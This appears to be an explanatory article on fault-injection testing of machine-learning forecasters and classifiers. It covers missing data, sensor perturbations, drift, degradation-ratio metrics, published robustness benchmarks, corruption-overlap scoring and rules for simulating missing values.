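# Testing machine-learning models with missing data, perturbed inputs and drift together

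## What does a fault-injection test of a learned model measure?

Fault injection tests a system by damaging it on purpose and observing the effect. Engineers used it first on computer hardware and then on software. In machine learning, the tester usually damages the input data by deleting some values, adding noise to others or shifting a whole run of readings, then measures how much worse the model's predictions become under each kind of damage. For instance, the tester might find that a six-hour gap in the input doubles a forecasting model's error.

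Ordinary evaluation does not measure how a model performs when its inputs are faulty. Developers hold back part of their data during training, score the finished models on that part and prefer the one with the lowest error. The held-back data are usually about as clean as the training data. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (2026) describes a field that still ranks forecasting models almost entirely this way.

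### The predictor and its faults

Consider a utility that forecasts electricity load from hourly meter readings. The forecaster takes in the last two weeks of readings and predicts the next four days. (On hourly data, these are the window lengths that Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, used for their forecasting benchmark, which includes a load dataset with 321 channels.)

Before readings reach the trained model, other code usually fills gaps, removes implausible values and rescales the numbers. The predictor is the trained model plus all of those steps, and a fault test has to run all of it. *JENGA* (Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann, 2021), a paper on a software library for corrupting test data, gives an example from industry. A linear model used people's ages, some records had no age, and an engineer who didn't know the model wrote code that replaced each missing age with zero.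 The model then treated those people as toddlers, an error that testing the model alone would not have found.

In the same paper, Schelter and colleagues show how much the filling step matters. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether a person has a high income, then deleted between 1% and 99% of the values in one column at a time. They filled in the missing values with a constant placeholder, the column's most frequent value, or the output of a second trained model. No filling method was best in every case. Deleting marital status did the most harm, while deleting the type of employer made almost no difference. A claim about how robust logistic regression is to missing data therefore needs to specify the column and the filling method.

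A fault is a defined change that the tester deliberately makes to the input data or to the process that produces them. The fault operator is the function that makes this change. Zhao and colleagues define it as a map from one array of readings (time steps by channels) to another of the same shape. They give it parameters that an expert in the field would recognise, such as the fault's start time, duration and size, and the channels it affects. One simple operator, from the Jenga library, multiplies a duration column by 1,000 in a random fraction of rows, which imitates a programmer recording milliseconds where the model expects seconds.

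The three kinds of fault that matter most here are missing data, perturbations and drift. Data are missing when values that should be in the input are absent, as when a radio link fails at 2 a.m. and a meter delivers nothing until 8. A perturbation changes recorded values but not the correct prediction. If the meter records one hour at ten times the true load, the city's actual electricity use is the same, and so is the correct forecast for tomorrow.

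Drift is a lasting change over time, either in the sensor or in what it measures. In sensor drift, the meter ages and its readings gradually rise while real consumption stays the same. In distribution drift, the meter still works but consumption patterns change, for example when households replace gas boilers with heat pumps and cold mornings bring a peak that the training data never contained. Distribution drift may change the correct forecast but sensor drift does not, so the two need different tests.

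### From two predictions to four numbers

The basic measurement has five steps.

1. Take a test case that played no part in training: two weeks of readings, and the load that actually followed.
2. Run the predictor on the clean readings.
3. Apply the fault operator to a copy of those readings.
4. Run the same predictor, without retraining it, on the damaged copy.
5. Compare both forecasts with the load that actually followed.

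The test scores the forecasts made with and without the fault against the same correct answer, so any difference in error comes from the fault. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) keeps the target fixed for this reason. It excludes changes in the underlying process from its scored faults because those need a different target.

A single case is weak evidence, so testers repeat the procedure over many cases and, when the operator is random, over many draws. Schelter and colleagues repeated each configuration ten times. Zhao and colleagues used 20 pairs of clean and faulted windows for each of 120 configurations.

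Here is a small invented example, with a four-hour forecast and loads in megawatts:

| Hour | Actual load | Forecast from clean input | Forecast from faulted input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 51 | 53 |
| 2 | 52 | 52 | 53 |
| 3 | 55 | 53 | 50 |
| 4 | 53 | 52 | 52 |

Forecasters commonly score themselves by mean squared error: take each miss, square it, and average. The clean forecast misses by 1, 0, −2 and −1, so its squared misses add up to 6 and average 1.5. That is the clean error. The forecast from the faulted input misses by 3, 1, −5 and −1, the squares add up to 36, and the fault-time error is 9. The difference is 7.5. The degradation ratio, which is fault-time error divided by clean error, is 6. A ratio of 1 would mean that the fault did no harm. (Ratios slightly below 1 also turn up. In the results of Zhao and colleagues, one mild type of fault made the classical ARIMA model about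 1% *better* on average.)

The difference and the ratio can rank predictors differently by robustness. Suppose a second forecaster has a clean error of 6 and a fault-time error of 13.5. Its difference is also 7.5, but its ratio is 2.25. It looks far more robust than the first forecaster by the ratio, even though its forecasts are worse both with and without the fault.

This happens with real models. Of the 21 that Zhao and colleagues tested, N-BEATS had the lowest clean error, 0.449, and a fault-time error of 21.59. FEDformer's errors were 1.072 clean and 24.29 with faults. N-BEATS was more accurate in both conditions, but its ratio of fault-time error to clean error, averaged over six datasets, was 54.6, compared with 22.6 for FEDformer. A very small clean error in the denominator inflates the ratio.

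A bad model can also have a low degradation ratio. On a dataset of freeway traffic, Windmann and colleagues included a naive forecaster that repeats the previous day. Its error rose by a factor of only 1.21 under the fault that affected it most, but its clean error was 1.27, compared with 0.453 for PatchTST, the best model on that dataset. Reports should therefore give both errors alongside the ratio, as both benchmarks do.

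Papers use different conventions, so published scores are hard to compare at a glance. *Quantifying Robustness* (Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues, 2025) inverts the ratio, putting clean error in the numerator, so 1 still means no loss but a collapse in performance gives a score near 0. The example above would score about 0.17.

The 2025 framework and the 2026 benchmark also average at different stages. The framework computes a ratio for each test window and then averages the ratios, whereas the benchmark averages the errors first and then divides. If one window's error goes from 1 to 3 and another's stays at 9, the first method gives 2 and the second gives 1.2. Neither is wrong, but the first gives much more weight to windows with a low initial error.

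### From circuit pins to forecasters

Fault injection is decades older than its use on learned models. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) surveyed the hardware and software versions. Hardware testers attached probes to a chip's pins and forced extra current through them, or exposed the chip to heavy-ion radiation to flip bits inside it. One Swedish system, FIST, placed a two-processor computer in a vacuum chamber, exposed one processor to the radiation and used the other as a reference, just as a modern test uses a clean run.

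Software injection needed no special equipment. Testers altered a program's instructions before loading it, or interrupted it while it ran and overwrote parts of its memory.

The Ballista project at Carnegie Mellon University moved the injection point to a program's inputs. Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998), in *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*, tested up to 233 function calls on each of ten operating systems. They passed each function combinations of ordinary and awkward values, such as zero, minus one, the largest possible integer and a null pointer. With every function weighted equally, the failure rate was between 10% and 23%, depending on the system.

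Ballista counted only crashes and hangs as failures, which made it easy to run because the tester didn't need to know the right output. For the same reason, it could not find what Kropp and colleagues call silent failures, in which a function should report an error but instead finishes as if it had succeeded. Nearly all of a learned predictor's failures are silent. Given a week of readings from a broken meter, it will return a normal-looking forecast. Catching such a failure requires knowing the correct answer, so a fault test of a learned model needs test cases with known outcomes and must measure prediction error instead of counting crashes.

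*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) standardised the approach for image classification with ImageNet-C, a set of photographs damaged by 15 kinds of algorithmic corruption, including blur, noise, weather effects and compression. Jenga brought similar tests to tables in 2021. By 2026, such tests could be a routine part of a paper on another subject. *Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), which proposes a method for detecting anomalies in tables, includes tests with test-time noise, deleted values, rescaled columns and scrambled categories.

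For time series, the two Windmann benchmarks and TS-Fault appeared in 2025 and 2026. Zhao and colleagues argue that forecasting needs its own fault operators because real faults have temporal structure. A frozen sensor produces an event with a beginning and an end, often on several channels at once, and independent random noise cannot reproduce this pattern.

### Attacks and failure rates

Much of the research on "robustness" concerns a different test, the adversarial attack, in which someone searches for the small change to an input that most worsens the output of one particular model. An attacker with access to the load forecaster could compute tiny changes to the 336 hourly readings that together push the forecast as far off as possible, whereas the errors from a broken meter aren't chosen for their effect on the forecast.

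Hendrycks and Dietterich put the contrast in two formulas. For a classifier $f$, an input $x$ with correct label $y$, and a corruption $c$ from a set $C$, corruption robustness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[P(f(c(x)) = y)\right],$$

the model's accuracy averaged over corruptions that know nothing about it. Adversarial robustness is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P(f(x + \delta) = y),$$

the accuracy that survives the worst added change $\delta$ within a small budget $b$. The first is an average and the second a minimum, and a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the other.

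Available software tools mostly use the second meaning. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) found 28 robustness tools on GitHub, most of them built around attacks on deep-learning models. Only five had received any new code in the 180 days before January 21, 2026.

In a middle case, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, search for the most damaging errors that could plausibly occur, such as wages that go missing mainly for uninsured patients. Their system, SAVAGE, tries different choices of which columns influence which errors and tunes each candidate to worsen the final score as much as possible. It treats everything from data cleaning to training as a black box. Corrupting around 5% of the data in this way did far more harm than random or hand-made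 errors, so a random fault test can understate how bad realistic errors get. TS-Fault is also slightly targeted, since it places each fault in a stretch of the input that matters for the forecast, but it doesn't tailor the fault to each model under test.

Reliability in the field also depends on how often each fault occurs, which a fault test does not measure. For the forecaster with a clean error of 1.5 and a fault-time error of 9, a fault present 1% of the time gives an average error in service of 0.99 × 1.5 + 0.01 × 9, or about 1.6, an increase that would probably go unnoticed. If the fault is present 20% of the time, the average is 3.0, twice the clean error.

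Hsueh and colleagues made the same point about hardware when they wrote that injecting faults cannot provide a mean time between failures. Engineers have to measure that by recording a working system over a long period, and failures may be too rare, and conditions too varied, for good statistics. Kropp and colleagues also said that they were not predicting failure rates in normal use, and Windmann and colleagues caution in their 2026 paper that their scores cannot be used to certify a system as safe.

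### One fault at a time

Most of these tests inject a single fault per run so that the engineer knows which fault caused the extra error and what to fix. Testing faults singly also takes fewer runs. At a single intensity, eight faults need eight runs, but they form 28 possible pairs and 56 triples. Windmann and colleagues (2026) inject faults singly to isolate their effects and name combinations as an open question. Zhao and colleagues build their operators so that a tester can chain them, but also leave the systematic study of chains for later.

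Single-fault runs cannot show interaction, the part of the combined damage that the separate effects don't predict. Suppose the load forecaster's cleaning code fills every gap by repeating the last reading. A six-hour gap on a quiet night and a one-hour spike each do little harm alone. But if the spike comes just before the gap, the code copies it into all six missing hours, and the model receives seven hours of false peak load.

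Interactions between inputs can also hide a fault. In several of the operating systems that Kropp and colleagues tested, the function that writes data to a file crashed when it received an invalid memory address and a normal length. When the length was zero, the function returned normally and the invalid address went unnoticed. Their tests of parameter combinations also found failures that testing one or two parameters at a time would have missed.

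Faults in the field often share a cause, so they occur together more often than their separate frequencies suggest. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a power grid entering emergency operation. The load pattern changes, and around the same time the monitoring system drops blocks of the readings that the forecaster uses.

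## Which faults belong in the test?

A useful fault list contains faults that the predictor is likely to meet, each different enough from the rest to be worth the extra runs. Most of the ways a tester could damage a set of readings would never happen to the system under test. The tester should also record which faults they left out.

### Drawing up the list

A workable procedure has four steps.

1. Collect candidates from incident logs, maintenance records and published studies of faults in similar systems. The logs show what has already gone wrong in this system. The studies cover faults that nobody recorded or that haven't happened yet.
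2. Group the candidates by what they do to the data. A flat battery and a cut cable are different problems for a repair crew, but both leave the same gap in the readings.
3. Merge or drop near-duplicates.
4. Write down each fault left out, with the reason.

For the load forecaster, the result might look like this (the log entries are invented):

| Log entry | Effect on the readings | Decision |
|---|---|---|
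| Radio link to one meter fails overnight | Gap in one channel | Include |
| One meter freezes | One channel repeats its last value | Merge with the gap in one channel if the cleaning code fills gaps with the last value |
| Central server restarts | Gap in every channel at once | Include separately |
| Software update switches megawatts to kilowatts | Values 1,000 times too large | Include |
| Meter clocks miss the change to summer time | Readings shifted by an hour | Include |
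| Many households install heat pumps | Readings correct, pattern new | Leave for a separate test of distribution drift |
| Intruder alters readings to mislead the forecaster | Changes aimed at this model | Exclude, and refer to the security team |

Whether the frozen meter belongs in the test depends on the cleaning code. If the code fills gaps by repeating the last reading, the model receives the same flat line whether the meter froze or the link failed. Some predictors instead give the model a marker for each missing hour. The marker would reveal the gap, but a frozen meter keeps sending plausible values, which would go unmarked unless a separate detector caught them. Windmann and colleagues make this point about two faults in their own benchmark.

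Readers can use the record of exclusions to judge how far a claim of robustness extends. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) requires auditors to include this record. The auditor first states whether the audit covers attacks, ordinary faults or both, and then lists the specific conditions tested and those excluded.

### The eight faults in SensorFault-Bench

SensorFault-Bench, a 2026 forecasting benchmark, is a useful model because Windmann and colleagues published their criteria for selecting faults. A fault qualified only if studies of sensor data or experts in the field had documented it, it recurred in working systems, and it could change the readings a forecaster receives. They didn't require an estimate of how often a fault occurs.

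For practical reasons, a tester must also be able to create the fault easily from recorded data, without a simulator or access to the model's internals, and to set its intensity with a single number. These rules exclude some real and serious faults. For instance, if a controller reacts to a false temperature reading by shutting a valve, the process itself changes, and testing that case would require simulating the plant.

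Eight faults met the criteria, in three classes:

| Class | Fault | What happens to the readings | Where studies have documented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Drift | A constant offset raises them | Aerospace sensors with a bias of 1.2% to 60% of the nominal value |
| Value | Attenuation | They shrink by a constant factor | Aerospace sensors with gain factors of 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Value | Noise | Random errors appear throughout | Sensor networks and process monitoring |
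| Value | Spike | One reading per channel is far too high | Isolated outliers in sensor networks |
| Timing | TimeStretch | Half of the input plays back too slowly | Poor timestamps and delays in factories |
| Timing | TimeCompress | Half of the input plays back too fast, and the last value may then repeat | Delayed entries and clock errors in industrial event logs |
| Availability | StuckSensor | Some channels freeze | Sensors stuck at one value |
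| Availability | MissingData | All channels drop out together, and the last values repeat | Transmission delays in an industrial data system |

The timing faults are the least familiar. For example, if five consecutive readings from one channel are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, stretching them in time by a factor of two gives 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. Every value is plausible, but the channel now lags behind the others.

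StuckSensor and MissingData both give the model flat lines, as in the frozen-meter example. StuckSensor freezes up to half of the channels, each over its own stretch of time, while MissingData affects every channel at the same moment, so the model cannot use a neighbouring sensor instead.

The 2025 framework from Windmann and colleagues contained close equivalents of all eight faults in the 2026 benchmark, plus two for sensors that report discrete states, such as whether a valve is open or closed. In one, the sensor reports an invalid state, and in the other it flips back and forth between two valid ones. The four datasets in the 2026 benchmark have only one discrete channel among them, a wind-direction code, so those two faults would have applied to almost none of the data. An engineer testing a plant with many valves and switches should include them.

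### Datasets, models and scores

Windmann and colleagues tested forecasters on four sets of hourly data. In each case, the model received the previous 96 hours.

| Dataset | Input | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing Air Tiantan | 12 pollution and weather channels | Fine-particle pollution over the next 6 hours |
| Penmanshiel WT08 | 65 channels from one wind turbine | Power output over the next 6 hours |
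| ETTh1 | 7 channels from an electricity transformer | All 7 channels over the next 96 hours |
| Traffic | 862 road sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area | All 862 channels over the next 96 hours |

They trained five kinds of model on each dataset: DLinear, a linear model; GRU, a recurrent network; ModernTCN, a convolutional network; PatchTST, a transformer; and TSMixer, a network of simple fully connected layers. For comparison, they added a naive forecaster that repeats earlier readings and Chronos-2, a large pretrained model that they didn't train further. They chose the trained models' settings using only clean data, so no model gained an advantage by seeing the scored faults beforehand.

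For each model and dataset, they ran the eight faults one at a time over a range of intensities. They reported the clean error, the fault-time error under whichever fault hurt that model most, and the degradation ratio under that same fault. They used the worst fault instead of the average because averaging one severe failure with seven mild results could hide it. The worst fault can differ between models, so an engineer who cares about one fault should compare the models' errors under that fault.

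On three of the four datasets, the model with the lowest clean error did not have the lowest fault-time error:

| Dataset | Lowest clean error | Its fault-time error | Lowest fault-time error | Its clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Air Tiantan | GRU, 0.281 | 0.352 | GRU, 0.352 | 0.281 |
| Penmanshiel WT08 | ModernTCN, 0.336 | 0.397 | GRU, 0.368 | 0.346 |
| ETTh1 | PatchTST, 0.431 | 0.566 | DLinear, 0.548 | 0.438 |
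| Traffic | PatchTST, 0.453 | 0.759 | ModernTCN, 0.728 | 0.575 |

The same models led when Windmann and colleagues repeated the training twice with different random seeds, but some of the margins are small. When the researchers gave mild faults more weight, ModernTCN took the lead under faults on the turbine data and PatchTST did so on Traffic. Each already had the lowest error on clean data for that dataset. An engineer who expects mostly mild faults might reasonably keep the model with the lowest clean error.

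Chronos-2 had the highest degradation ratio on both ETTh1 (1.448) and Traffic (1.911), each time because of StuckSensor. Windmann and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that because the model was not trained on the dataset, it has to infer from context whether a flat line is a broken sensor or a quiet period. They did not test this explanation.

### The worst fault depends on the forecast

On the air-quality and turbine data, a value fault, most often noise, did the most damage in 13 of 14 cases. On ETTh1 and Traffic, an availability fault did the most damage for all seven models.

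These pairs of datasets differ in several ways at once, including the number of channels, the length of the forecast and whether the model forecasts one channel or all of them. Windmann and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment within ETTh1. They kept all seven input channels and the same fault rules, but had the models forecast only the transformer's oil temperature instead of all seven channels. With a 96-hour forecast, the worst fault moved from the availability class to the value class for all seven models. For PatchTST, for example, it changed from StuckSensor, with a degradation ratio of 1.312, to Attenuation, with a ratio of 1.757.

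In the six-hour forecast, changing the target moved the worst fault to the value class for six of the seven models. The exception was DLinear, for which Attenuation was already the worst fault. Changing only the forecast length had much less effect on which class was worst.

A frozen sensor does limited harm, probably in part because oil temperature changes slowly and an old reading is still a good guide. At six hours, the naive forecaster's error on clean data is 0.021, close to the best trained models' error of about 0.018. Noise goes straight into the forecast and raised the naive forecaster's error to 0.160.

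A fault ranking for the utility's forecasts of every meter may not apply to its forecasts of one substation, even with the same inputs. It is safer to retest every fault on the list whenever the target changes.

Dropping a fault because it did little harm in one round of tests is also risky. In the main results, Spike was not the worst fault for any model on any dataset. But when Windmann and colleagues retrained PatchTST on the Beijing data with another random seed, Spike raised its error by a factor of 3.46. The retrained model's error on clean data did not reveal this weakness, since it was 0.333, slightly better than the first version's 0.338.

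The choice of faults also affects which remedies appear to work. Windmann and colleagues tried seven methods for making forecasters more robust, and a test with only value faults would have made one of them, adversarial training, look like a general solution. This method trains the model on inputs altered to increase its error. On average, it lowered the worst degradation ratio by 0.136 on the Beijing data and by 0.059 on the turbine data, where value faults dominated. It made no difference on ETTh1, and on Traffic the ratio rose by 0.023, although the error during faults fell slightly. Training on faulty examples, using different fault types from the eight in the test, gave its most consistent gains on Traffic.

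RevIN rescales each channel using that channel's own average and spread over the input window, then reverses the scaling in the forecast. It lowered the average clean error on Traffic by 0.063 but raised the worst degradation ratio by 0.267, possibly because a long-lasting fault changes the average and spread that RevIN relies on. A test limited to brief faults could easily miss this weakness.

### Faults in tables

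Sensor faults are a poor guide to the errors in a table of customers or product reviews. Schelter and colleagues built the Jenga library around errors they had seen in business applications, which they summarise as missing values, outliers, typos and noisy measurements. Some of Jenga's operators delete values, add random noise, or multiply values by 10, 100 or 1,000. Others swap entries between two columns, as when someone types a surname into the first-name field, or replace characters with accented ones, as when a program reads text in the wrong encoding.

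Missing values, noise, scaling errors and outliers are on both lists. The swapped columns and garbled text have no counterpart in SensorFault-Bench, and the timing faults don't apply to a table whose rows have no order.

Most of the tabular faults come from people and software, so a test that included only hardware failures would miss them. Schelter and colleagues describe one incident in which the code that prepared data for training and the code that prepared it for live predictions ran in different cloud environments. The two versions gradually diverged and introduced errors that were hard to detect. Schelter and colleagues also mention badly configured data stores that garbled text in non-Western languages, and wrong dates caused by holidays that move from year to year.

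Once there is a list of candidates, the system's existing data checks help to set priorities. Schelter and colleagues trained a model to predict whether readers would find a video-game review helpful. They then set up automatic checks on the type, completeness and permitted values of each column, and applied 250 random corruptions. For each one, they recorded whether the checks raised an alarm and whether the model's AUC fell by more than 3%. (AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones: 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

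The checks caught 88 corruptions that harmed the predictions and missed 48. They passed 75 harmless ones and raised 39 unnecessary alarms. In one of the missed corruptions, the star ratings had been multiplied, and no check covered their range. In another, the text of the reviews had the wrong encoding.

Faults like those 48 deserve the most attention, because nothing stops them from reaching the model. Some of the harmless corruptions were in columns the model never used. A tester can drop such faults from the list and note the reason, at least until someone adds the column to the model.

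### Why near-duplicates distort the result

Suppose a test includes three faults: noise, a gap and a unit error. Forecaster A's error triples under noise and rises by 20% under each of the other two. Forecaster B's error rises by 50% under noise and triples under each of the other two. The average degradation ratio is 1.8 for A and 2.5 for B, so A looks more robust.

Now the tester replaces the single noise fault with three slightly different kinds of noise, and both forecasters respond to each kind as they did to the first. A's average rises to 2.28 and B's falls to 2.1. B now looks more robust, but only because the test counts A's weakness to noise three times.

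Reporting the worst fault, as Windmann and colleagues do, avoids this problem because duplicating a fault doesn't change the worst result, though running the duplicates still takes computing time.

Near-duplicates are not always obvious from a description. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, propose finding them by training a model on one corruption and testing whether it also becomes robust to another. If it does, and the same holds in the other direction, the two corruptions overlap.

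The procedure needs three copies of the same untrained network. One learns from clean images only (the standard model). The second, $m_1$, also learns from images with corruption $c_1$, and the third, $m_2$, from images with corruption $c_2$. The tester measures the accuracy of all three on clean images and on images with each corruption. The robustness of model $m$ to corruption $c$ is

$$R_c^m = \frac{A_c}{A_{\text{clean}}},$$

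its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. The overlap score is then

$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{standard}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{standard}}}\right)\right\}.$$

The first fraction compares the gain in robustness to $c_2$ from training on $c_1$ with the gain from training on $c_2$ itself. The second fraction swaps the two corruptions. A score of 1 means that training on either corruption works as well as training on the other, and a score of 0 means that, on balance, training on one does not improve robustness to the other.

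In an invented example, the standard model scores 0.50 on $c_1$ and 0.60 on $c_2$. Training on either corruption raises the score on that corruption to 0.90. Training on $c_1$ also raises the score on $c_2$ to 0.84, and training on $c_2$ raises the score on $c_1$ to 0.74. The fractions are 0.24/0.30 = 0.8 and 0.24/0.40 = 0.6, so the overlap is their mean, 0.7.

The same formula would work for forecasters with the degradation ratio in place of $R$. A lower ratio is better, so the numerator and denominator of each fraction both become negative and the signs cancel.

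Laugros and colleagues applied the score to the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's set of damaged photographs. The different kinds of noise overlapped heavily with one another, as did the broader group of corruptions that damage fine texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression). Two network designs gave very similar results.

They then divided the benchmark into two groups. The first held the eight corruptions that overlapped most: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, and pixelation. The second held the other seven, such as fog, brightness and contrast. They compared an ordinary network with four networks that other researchers had trained to resist corruption. The scores below are error rates relative to those of an older network, AlexNet, so lower is better. The last two columns give scores for two corruptions that Laugros and colleagues added, one that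 paints over the edges of the image and one that covers a square patch of it.

| Network | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| Augmix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four networks improved more on the overlapping group. ANT gained 21 points there and only 5 on the rest. The benchmark counts some weaknesses several times, so its average makes ANT's improvement look broader than it is. Three of the four supposedly robust networks did worse than the ordinary one on the two added corruptions, which overlap with none of the original 15 and exposed weaknesses the benchmark had missed.

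Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a new corruption to a benchmark only if it doesn't overlap with any already there. Few testers will be able to apply that rule to a whole list of faults, because the ImageNet-C analysis required 30 trained models and two weeks on one graphics processor. A more practical approach is to group faults by their effect on the data and use the overlap score only for doubtful pairs.

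It also helps to look at the two fractions before averaging them. Values of 1 and 0 give an overlap of 0.5, as do values of 0.5 and 0.5, but the first pair means robustness carries over in one direction only. In that case, the tester should keep the fault that protects the model against both when the model is trained on it.

### Lost sensors and noisy sensors

Missing channels and noisy channels both deprive a model of information. Kurosawa (2026), in *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, examined whether one test could cover both, using models that detect events in sensor recordings. The data came from Japanese earthquake sensors, a fibre-optic cable in a borehole in Utah, and vibration sensors on machinery, all converted to eight channels.

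Kurosawa compared four models: a convolutional network, a temporal convolutional network (TCN), a small transformer, and a larger design called CEPHALON with many parallel pathways. All four had the same training, including sensor dropout, which blanks each channel with 20% probability in every training example. The tests either blanked some channels or added noise to the recordings. At the noise level shown here, the noise had about 1.8 times the signal's power.

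| Model | AUC, clean | AUC, 4 of 8 sensors lost | AUC, 7 of 8 sensors lost | AUC, strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCN | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.750 | 0.532 |
| Convolutional | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.744 | 0.572 |
| Transformer | 0.991 | 0.899 | 0.698 | 0.805 |
| CEPHALON | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.586 | 0.939 |

The ranking with seven sensors lost is the exact reverse of the ranking under noise, though Kurosawa advises caution about that condition because a single remaining sensor gives every model very little information. With four sensors lost, three of the models perform almost equally, but they are far apart under noise, where the two convolutional models are barely better than guessing. A test with only missing sensors would not have shown this.

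Within a single model, however, the two kinds of robustness did improve together. Kurosawa trained CEPHALON with and without sensor dropout. With four sensors lost, its AUC was 0.982 with dropout training and 0.741 without. Dropout training also helped against noise, although it never included added noise. Under even stronger noise than in the table, the AUC was 0.899 with dropout training and 0.603 without.

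An overlap score measured in one type of model may not hold for another. Someone who measured how robustness carries over between faults in CEPHALON alone might conclude that noise and sensor loss are near-duplicates and drop the noise test, but the convolutional models had the same sensor-dropout training and still failed under noise. Laugros and colleagues found similar overlaps in two image networks, though both were convolutional. Before merging two faults, a tester should check that they overlap in every type of model being compared.

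Sometimes one fault should be listed as two. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* covers models that analyse sensor data from 11,573 experimental runs of the MAST fusion device. Randomly scattered missing readings raised one recurrent network's error by 57%, and filling each gap with the last valid reading removed nearly all of that increase. Corrupting the final readings before the prediction raised the same network's error by 212%, and filling in the last valid reading helped little. The list for the load forecaster should therefore have separate entries for a gap last week and a gap in the past hour.

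## How should missing values and drift be simulated?

A fault list entry such as "gap in one channel" does not specify which readings disappear, so the tester has to write a rule for that. The choice of rule affects the result, because the values that go missing in practice often differ from those that remain. Drift also needs a rule, and the tester has to score forecasts carefully because only some kinds of drift change the correct forecast.

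### Why a value is missing

Statisticians classify missing data by what the probability of absence depends on, using a scheme that Donald Rubin proposed in 1976. Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2025), in *Still More Shades of Null*, state it in terms of the complete record $X$, the part that remains visible, $X_{\text{obs}}$, and an indicator $R$ that equals 1 where a value is absent:

- Missing completely at random (MCAR): $P(R \mid X) = P(R)$. Nothing in the record affects the probability. A server that drops one message in four, whatever the message contains, produces this pattern.
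- Missing at random (MAR): $P(R \mid X) = P(R \mid X_{\text{obs}})$. The probability depends only on values that remain visible. A radio link might fail more often in freezing weather while the temperature record stays complete.
- Missing not at random (MNAR): $P(R \mid X) \neq P(R \mid X_{\text{obs}})$. The probability depends on the missing value itself, or on something else that the data do not contain. A meter that overheats under heavy load loses mostly high readings.

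To simulate MCAR, MAR or MNAR data, the tester gives each reading a probability of being missing, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and deletes the reading if the number is below the probability. In the table below, which uses invented data, the MCAR rule uses a probability of 0.25 throughout. The MAR rule uses 0.4 when the temperature is below zero and 0.1 otherwise. The MNAR rule uses 0.4 when the load is 55 megawatts or more and 0.1 otherwise. Half the hours are cold and half have a high load, so each rule deletes a quarter of the readings on average.

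| Hour | Temperature (°C) | Load (MW) | Random number | MCAR | MAR | MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 58 | 0.31 | 58 | absent | absent |
| 2 | −3 | 52 | 0.12 | absent | absent | 52 |
| 3 | −1 | 50 | 0.83 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | −2 | 57 | 0.72 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| 5 | 3 | 60 | 0.22 | absent | 60 | absent |
| 6 | 5 | 56 | 0.55 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| 7 | 6 | 48 | 0.90 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 8 | 4 | 51 | 0.64 | 51 | 51 | 51 |

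Both rules happen to delete two readings, but the errors differ when the cleaning code fills each gap with the average of the remaining loads. Under MCAR, it fills in 53.3 for true values of 52 and 60, so one guess is slightly high and the other is low. Under MNAR, it fills in 52.3 for true values of 58 and 60, so both guesses are well below the truth. Eight rows are too few to prove much, but the low bias under MNAR comes from the rule itself, which mostly removes high loads and so lowers the average of the rest.

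The name "missing at random" (MAR) is misleading, since the MAR rule deletes more loads in cold hours. The temperature column explains this pattern, so good cleaning code can correct for it. If the utility did not record temperature, the same icy radio link could make the loads missing not at random (MNAR).

A tester usually cannot tell from incomplete data whether the gaps are MAR or MNAR, because the evidence is in the missing values. That is a reason to run all three rules. For a tester with time for only one, MCAR is the easiest to write but probably the least realistic. Khan and colleagues say that it rarely holds in practice, and Zhu and colleagues, who built SAVAGE, found that gaps in census tables are mostly systematic.

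Khan and colleagues wrote rules of this kind for seven datasets about people. In their diabetes data, the MAR rule hid the answer about family history more often for women (0.2) than for men (0.1). The MNAR rule hid it more often when the answer was yes (0.25) than when it was no (0.05). They label these figures as probabilities within each group, but each pair adds up to the intended overall rate of 0.3, so the figures may be shares of all records. Using 0.2 and 0.1 as within-group probabilities would delete less than 20% of the column. Counting the deleted values after each run would reveal such a shortfall.

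*When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* (Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso, 2026) uses another MNAR rule, which removes mainly values in the lowest quarter of a column. This resembles data from an instrument that can't register values below its detection limit.

### Gaps that last

The rules above determine separately whether each reading is missing. This works for a table of customers but not for meter data, because a radio link that fails at 2 a.m. is usually still down at 3 a.m.

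A simple way to simulate outages uses two probabilities. In every hour that the link is working, it fails with probability $a$. In every hour that it is down, it recovers with probability $b$. The average outage then lasts $1/b$ hours, and the long-run share of missing hours is

$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

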